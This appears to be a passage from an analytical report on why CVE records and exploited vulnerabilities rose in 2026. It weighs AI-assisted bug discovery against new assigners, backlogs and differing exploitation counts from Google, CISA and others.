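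The timing of the increase only roughly fits an AI explanation. Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* found that serious records from a similar group of twenty companies were already rising in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that partners used the model before the announcement, which could explain some of the increase in March. Earlier models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, had also started finding bugs by then.

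Most of the new records also don't seem to cover trivial bugs. High and critical flaws made up 41% of records in October 2025 and 50% in October 2026, and adding many trivial bugs would normally lower that share. Assigners rate severity differently, though, so some of the increase could come from a change in who issued the records.

Growth is also uneven across assigners. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* examined the 100 most prolific assigners and found that only 24 had sped up measurably in the previous 18 months. The catalogue's overall growth rate had already increased in October 2022, before the current AI tools existed. AI could still have caused the increase at those 24 assigners if they receive most AI-assisted reports.

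New assigners also add to the total. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Gamblin argued that more organizations now identify and report flaws that would previously have gone undocumented. When a software maker takes over assignment from MITRE, the total may not change, but a maker that starts recording its own bugs can add records that nobody would have issued otherwise. None of these sources gives the number of records from assigners that joined recently.

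Clearing a backlog of old cases can raise the current year's count, while a growing backlog can lower it by delaying records for flaws already found. Participants at the forum described growing queues and overloaded software makers. Anthropic's unpublished findings are part of this backlog. The 2026 total could therefore include some discoveries from earlier years and miss many from this one.

### Counting exploited vulnerabilities

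A stricter unit is the exploited vulnerability, a flaw that someone has used in a real attack. Google recorded 127 of these in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The 2026 total is 11% higher despite covering four fewer months, so the table uses monthly averages. Its CVE record counts come from Epoch AI, and all its other data comes from Google.

| Unit | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Growth |
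|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | 3,983 | 7,114 | 79% |
| Exploited vulnerability | 10.6 | 17.6 | 67% |
| Exploited zero-day | 8 | 11 | 38% |
| Exploited vulnerability rated High Risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 | 302% |

On the same basis, exploited vulnerabilities grew almost as fast as disclosures. Disclosures appeared to double while exploitation rose only slightly, mostly because the disclosure figure compares January with August and the exploitation figure compares eight months with twelve. The exploitation figure is uncertain because the counts are small. If the exploited flaws were independent, a 95% interval for the growth would run from about 31% to 112%.

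Zero-days are flaws that attackers use before the software's maker knows about them. Most of the growth came from n-days, which are already public and have a patch, and which rose from roughly 2.5 to 7 a month. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements. If so, publishing more fixes also gives attackers more material to study. Users who install the fixes quickly are still safer.

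Other lists of exploited flaws give different totals. The US agency CISA had added 324 flaws to its list by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 that KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted for 2025. Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists, recorded 674 in eight months, nearly five times Google's number. It dates each flaw by its first appearance on one of those lists, which can be long after the first attack.

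The share of flaws that attackers exploit varies just as much. Google puts it at 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, while VulnCheck finds a steady 1.4%, according to Cornelißen. A steady share means exploited flaws are increasing about as fast as records. Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, because allowing more organizations to issue records raises the number of records without causing more attacks.

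Neither series measures harm. The number of records includes flaws that nobody attacks, and the number of exploited vulnerabilities counts a flaw once even if attackers use it against thousands of companies. For example, an AI agent from Hacktron AI found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Six groups of attackers exploited it within a week of its disclosure, and some stole data, but it still counts once. Exploitation counts also miss attacks that nobody detects and those that don't need a software flaw, such as logging in with a stolen password. Measuring harm would require the number of victims or the size of their losses.

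Counting affected companies or products could show another trend. Greig reports that many of the year's disclosures came from a few vendors, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink. The number of affected vendors may therefore have grown more slowly than the number of records, but Greig doesn't give vendor counts for either year.

### How much of the rise came from AI

Estimates of AI's share range from less than 1% to more than half. The 442 CVE records that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic make up about 0.4% of the year's total. Gamblin estimated that all AI-discovered flaws made up less than 1% of records up to April. Both figures are minimums, because researchers don't have to disclose that they used AI, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE identifier.

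At the other end, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". A simple comparison with earlier growth gives some support for a large effect. The number of records grew by 40% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. At those rates, the catalogue would have gained about 51,000 to 60,000 records in 2026 by 21 November. It actually gained about 41,000 to 50,000 more than that, or 41% to 49% of all the year's records.

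That excess isn't a direct estimate of AI's contribution because it includes GitHub's old advisories and the effects of new assigners, and leaves out any flaws found by AI that would have been part of normal growth. AI can also increase the number of records without finding more flaws. Participants at the CVE Program's forum said AI helped them prepare descriptions faster, which could let assigners clear their queues sooner.

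AI may also be adding flaws to software. Google tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 in AI-related software, such as tools for running agents, compared with fewer than 600 in all of 2025. Some of these flaws are new because the software is new, but AI-related flaws make up only about 3% of the records from January to August. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) adds that programmers now write code faster with AI, which creates more places for bugs. CVE totals can't show the size of that effect because they don't separate recent bugs from old ones.

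The evidence therefore suggests that AI has greatly increased the number of flaws people find and record, especially since April, but not that software now contains twice as many. VulnCheck is unsure whether the surge will last or is a temporary effect of applying new models to existing code. Monthly totals should eventually fall if the models are mostly finding old bugs, but they could stay high if AI-written code keeps adding new ones.
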